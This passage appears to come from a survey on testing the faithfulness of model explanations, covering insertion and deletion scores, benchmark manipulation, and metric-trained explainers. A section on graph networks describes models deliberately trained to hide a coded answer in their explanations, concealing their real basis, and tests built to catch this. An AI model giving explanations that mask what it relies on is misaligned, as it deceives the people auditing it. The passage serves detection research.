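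Tomsett and colleagues found that the scores varied a lot between images and depended on implementation details, and that the tests didn't measure the same notion of fidelity. They conclude that such tests can rank explainers unreliably. Their evidence comes from one small network, and a low Krippendorff's alpha, which means that the ranking of explainers changes from image to image, doesn't rule out a real difference on average. An explainer that wins on 60 per cent of images will usually come first in a benchmark of a thousand, but someone who needs to trust one particular explanation learns little from that ranking.

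Blücher and colleagues look for a score that depends less on the filling. They note that benchmarks contradict one another partly because some remove the most influential features first and others the least influential. Combining the two orders gave them consistent rankings across 40 ways of filling in removed features. Insertion minus deletion also combines the two orders, provided both curves use the same filling. That fits the ConvNeXt results, where RISE stayed ahead of Integrated Gradients until the two curves used different fillings. But consistent rankings can still be wrong, since all 40 versions could favour the same wrong explainer if scattered pixels damage the classifier under every filling.

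### Choosing settings to favour a method

If the settings affect the result, a researcher can pick the ones that suit a favoured explainer. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) show how easy this is in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They used 18 combinations of settings common in the literature: three step sizes, three fillings (two kinds of noise and a blur), and the option of normalising the scores first. If normalising only rescales the scores, it can't affect the area, so there may be only nine combinations that differ in effect.

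They compared LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by removing random groups of pixels. For each explainer, they searched for settings that improved its deletion area relative to the other two. These are the results for 500 small chest X-rays from PneumoniaMNIST, where a low area is good:

| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common default | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
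| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Each explainer ranks first in a different row. Areas are comparable only within a row, because they grow with the number of steps. Every setting has precedents, so a reader who saw only one row would have no reason to be suspicious. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing just the filling from noise to blur moved LRP from last to first.

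The manipulation has a limited effect. On 100 ImageNet photographs, Saliency had the lowest area under the default settings and all three chosen ones. KernelSHAP's lead in the table is also only 0.40, or 2 per cent.

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the explainers under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. Across their four datasets, LRP came first with an average of 0.29 (0 is best), followed by KernelSHAP with 0.31 and Saliency with 0.41. Saliency came last even on ImageNet, where it had won under every setting they report individually, so it must have done worse under the other settings. Averaging leaves less room for manipulation, but it requires many more model runs, and someone still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

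### When the explainer and the test remove things the same way

Many explainers work by removing parts of the input, which gives them an advantage in a test that removes parts in the same way. For example, an explainer might set each pixel to zero in turn and score it by how much the output falls. Its top-ranked pixel is then the one whose removal lowers the output most. If the deletion test also sets one pixel at a time to zero, no other ranking can give a lower output after the first removal. If the test blurs pixels instead, this is no longer guaranteed, even with the same explainer and classifier.

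RISE and Integrated Gradients can benefit similarly on images, and most of Di Mauro and colleagues' edge rankings from Integrated Gradients benefited similarly on graphs.

If a user wants to know what happens when a pixel turns black, it is fair for an explainer that answers exactly that question to score best. But it is misleading for a paper to present that score as evidence of faithfulness in general, because a competitor may have described the same model correctly with a different definition of "missing".

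### Ra-NEM, an explainer trained on the area

Møller and colleagues go further than sharing a filling and train their explainer, Ra-NEM, directly on the area under the curve. Ra-NEM is a small neural network that takes the frozen classifier's internal representations of an image and scores every pixel in a single pass.

In the notation used earlier, $v(S)$ is the output for the class when only the pixels in $S$ keep their values. For an attribution $a$, the loss is

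$$\ell(a) = -v\big(\mathrm{top}_k(a+g)\big)$$

where $k$ is a random number of pixels and $g$ is random noise. Without the noise, averaging this loss over all $k$ gives minus the insertion AUC, so lowering the loss raises the area. The noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, which makes picking the top $k$ equivalent to drawing $k$ pixels without replacement, with higher-scoring pixels more likely to come up. This lets training try out pixels that currently rank just below the cutoff.

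The difficulty is that selecting the top $k$ has no useful gradient. A tiny change in a pixel's score usually leaves the selection as it was, and then suddenly swaps two pixels. Ra-NEM gets round this by using two versions of the mask:

1. To run the classifier, it uses a hard mask, with 1 for the selected pixels and 0 for the rest.
2. To compute gradients, it treats the mask as a smooth S-shaped function (a sigmoid) of how far each noisy score lies above or below the cutoff.

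The sigmoid's slope peaks at 0.25 at the cutoff and falls to about 0.05 at a distance of 3. Pixels close to being selected or dropped therefore tend to receive the largest gradients.

Training used 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with six values of $k$ for each and a random choice of zeros, blur or noise as the filling. The table shows insertion AUC minus deletion AUC on 1,000 other photographs. NEMt is an earlier trained explainer that looks for one small sufficient set of pixels.

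| Classifier | Ra-NEM | Best other explainer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 (NEMt) |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 (RISE) |

These gains are modest for a method designed to optimise the score directly. Ra-NEM's leads over RISE on ResNet50 and over Integrated Gradients on ViT were not significant at the paper's threshold of 0.001. Five further training runs on ResNet50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the figure in the table but above RISE. On VGG16, Ra-NEM came fifth of nine. Møller and colleagues suspect that it sometimes focuses on the wrong area because, once trained, it predicts a ranking without checking it against the classifier's output.

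One of their experiments addresses the problem of shared fillings. They trained versions of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with a single filling each, then tested them all with zeros for deletion and blur for insertion. The version trained only on noise, which neither curve uses, scored 0.465, compared with 0.464 for zeros, 0.450 for blur and 0.468 for all three. Training with the test's fillings therefore made almost no difference to Ra-NEM's scores here.

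They also checked other measures:

- **Minimal deletion set** is the share of the image that has to go before the predicted class changes. For ConvNeXt it was 21 per cent with Ra-NEM, 44 per cent with RISE and 53 per cent with Integrated Gradients.
- **Average sensitivity** measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Ra-NEM had the lowest average, 0.152, against 0.362 for RISE.
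- **Parameter randomisation** compares attributions before and after scrambling the classifier's weights. The rank correlation for Ra-NEM was 0.051, which shows that it doesn't simply outline the object whatever the classifier does.

The first check is hardly independent of the area, because it sets pixels to zero in ranked order, much as the deletion curve does. The other two are independent of it but test something weaker than faithfulness, since an explainer can be stable and sensitive to the weights and still rank the wrong pixels highest.

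### Whether to optimise the measure

Møller and colleagues defend training on the area by pointing out that many explainers already look for a small set of features that preserves the prediction. Training on the area extends this goal to sets of every size at once. If people want this from an explanation, it makes sense to optimise for it directly. They also argue that random set sizes and varied fillings guard against overfitting to one version of the test, and the experiment with noise supports this.

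The objection is that a high area is then no longer independent evidence. If an explainer designed on other grounds scores well, that gives some support to those grounds, whereas a good score for Ra-NEM mainly shows that its training worked. A trained explainer may also find patterns of visible pixels that happen to raise the classifier's score, even if those pixels had little effect on the classifier's response to the intact photograph. This would increase the area, and none of the three checks would reliably detect it.

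Both readings can be right, because they concern different uses of the score. Someone who wants the shortest list of pixels that sustains a prediction can accept Ra-NEM's area as it is, but finding out which pixels the classifier relied on requires evidence from a test that the explainer wasn't trained on.

Graph explainers can also be optimised for measures like those used to test them. RC-Explainer's training reward resembles the accuracy curve used to test it. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) searches for a connected subgraph with a limited number of edges, and defines fidelity by the characterization score, which is also commonly used to compare explainers.

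### Explanations that carry a hidden code

Training an explainer together with the model it explains creates a worse problem. In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) study self-explaining graph networks, in which an extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation and a classifier makes the prediction from that subgraph alone. The explanation can still be unfaithful, because the extractor receives the whole graph and can compute the answer itself, then encode it in the subgraph it selects.

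Their example is a dataset called RBGV, where the task is to say whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which carry no information. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node if there aren't. The classifier then needs to learn only that violet means "yes" and green means "no". The network always gives the right answer, but its explanations never include a red or blue node.

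Azzolin and colleagues prove that for five existing designs, this kind of solution achieves the best possible value of the training objective. They also deliberately trained networks to produce such explanations. In 11 of 12 combinations of network and dataset, the explanations matched the planted ones with an F1 score (a measure of overlap) of at least 92 per cent, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. A company could train a model this way to hide its reliance on a protected characteristic.

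These networks are good for evaluating faithfulness tests because the correct result is known. Each test could use up to 50 altered graphs per explanation. A sufficiency test rejected the explanation if any of these graphs changed the predicted class, and a necessity test rejected it if any left the class the same. The table gives the percentage of planted explanations rejected for one network, GSAT. MNISTsp turns handwritten digits into graphs, and SST2P consists of film-review sentences with an extra comma and full stop.

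| Dataset | Fidelity− | Fidelity+ | Robust fidelity− | Swapping the rest of the graph | EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | 12 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 49 |
| MNISTsp | 65 | 38 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 21 | 5 | 70 | 99 | 94 |
| SST2P | 51 | 19 | 14 | 7 | 62 |

The failures on RBGV have simple causes. If a tester keeps only the green node, no red or blue nodes remain, so blue doesn't outnumber red and the extractor selects green again. The prediction stays the same, so fidelity− is perfect. Deleting edges doesn't change the prediction either, because the network only counts nodes. Fidelity+ can fail in the opposite direction. The classifier does respond to the green node, so removing that node can make it look necessary.

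EST, the extension sufficiency test, is Azzolin and colleagues' proposal. It looks for the largest change in output over all graphs that contain the explanation $R$ and lie within the original graph $G$:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

If the explanation is the green node, removing enough red nodes puts blue in the majority and changes the answer, which shows that the green node wasn't sufficient. The test samples such graphs because trying them all is possible only for the smallest examples. More samples raised the rejection rate on RBGV to about 65 per cent.

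An insertion curve also includes graphs of this kind, but only those reached by adding nodes in one order. Suppose a graph has one green node, three red nodes and two blue ones, and the green node is ranked first. If the red nodes come next, the answer never changes and the curve looks perfect, but if a blue node comes next, the answer flips immediately. When an explanation scores green as 1 and everything else as 0, the tester's tie-breaking rule determines which node comes next.

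A test could get a perfect score on this benchmark by rejecting every explanation, so it matters that EST also accepts some. When GSAT was trained normally on MNISTsp, its explanations highlighted the digit, and EST rejected only 2.4 per cent of them. SMGNN, another self-explaining network, highlighted background pixels after normal training, even though nobody had planted those explanations. EST rejected 99.5 per cent of them, while fidelity− rejected 68.9 per cent.

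EST may reject a faithful explanation because an altered graph is unlike the training data, which Azzolin and colleagues accept as a consequence of making the test cautious. It also can't detect when an explanation includes unnecessary parts of the graph. On SST2P, GSAT returned the whole graph as its explanation, and EST rejected none of these explanations.

Most insertion and deletion tests evaluate explainers applied to an already trained network, where this failure is harder to produce. Ra-NEM's classifier, for example, is frozen and can't learn a new code from Ra-NEM, so Ra-NEM can only exploit the classifier's existing responses.

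### Two verdicts on gradient methods

Nerini and colleagues recommend a gradient method, Input×Gradient, as the default for graph networks, and Integrated Gradients did about as well in their benchmark. In *GInX-Eval*, gradient methods did no better on most datasets than edges chosen at random. Integrated Gradients appears in both studies, so the conflict isn't just about which methods count as gradient methods. The designs differ in several ways:

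| | Nerini and colleagues | *GInX-Eval* |
|---|---|---|
| Network tested | The original one | A copy fine-tuned on damaged graphs |
| Result recorded | Output for the explained prediction | Accuracy against the true label |
| Predictions | About nodes and links | About whole graphs |
| Parts changed | Features and edges, separately | Edges, along with some nodes |
| Extent of removal | Until the class changes, or 100 changes | Up to 90 per cent of edges |
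| Comparison with random | How often the output is lower, step by step | How far accuracy falls |

Any of these could account for some of the disagreement. Fine-tuning, for instance, can hide the fact that a ranking is correct if the copy learns to do without the top-ranked edges. Removing 90 per cent of a graph is also a poor test of the few edges at the top of a ranking, where Nerini and colleagues' test often stops. However, their comparison with random orders does not measure the size of the advantage.

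Random baselines also differ in how hard they are to beat. When a network classifies one node, many nearby edges may hardly matter, so a random order wastes steps on them. The random order in *GInX-Eval* was harder to beat, since even the annotated order rarely did much more damage.

Gradient methods also don't all measure the same thing, as *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* shows with a linear model. If one input has a weight of 3 and a value of 1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 10, the plain gradient ranks the first input higher. Setting each input to zero lowers the output by 3 and 10 respectively, so a deletion test rewards the order given by Input×Gradient. The plain gradient is also correct, but it measures the effect of small changes to the input. This doesn't explain the opposite conclusions about Integrated Gradients, though. Running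 both tests on the same networks, one design change at a time, would show which differences matter.

### Letting the use decide

Azzolin and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that faithfulness metrics for graphs are not interchangeable. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega argue that this is because faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of important features could mean either that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to support it. AOPC tests the first claim and insertion AUC tests the second, so an explanation can pass one test and fail the other without either test being wrong.

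On this view, a tester has to justify which altered inputs to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the justification has to come from how people will use the explanation.

One example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values, by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. This profile serves as the replacement value, and the purpose of the notice gives grounds for choosing it. A notice should explain why the application fell short and help the applicant to qualify next time. These aims favour a reference profile that only just qualifies over one that qualifies easily.

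The setting gives less guidance on interactions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

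For this applicant, the best order of features depends on whether the test is insertion or deletion. The best insertion order starts with late payments and inquiries, the same two reasons that the Shapley values give. The best deletion order starts with either credit history or credit use, followed by late payments. The deletion order is more useful to applicants if the notice is meant to direct them to the problem most worth fixing.

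But even for that purpose, deletion isn't the right test for every notice. If the lender adds a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. A deletion test that removes one factor at a time would show no effect at the first step, whichever factor it removed, although together they are the reason for the penalty.
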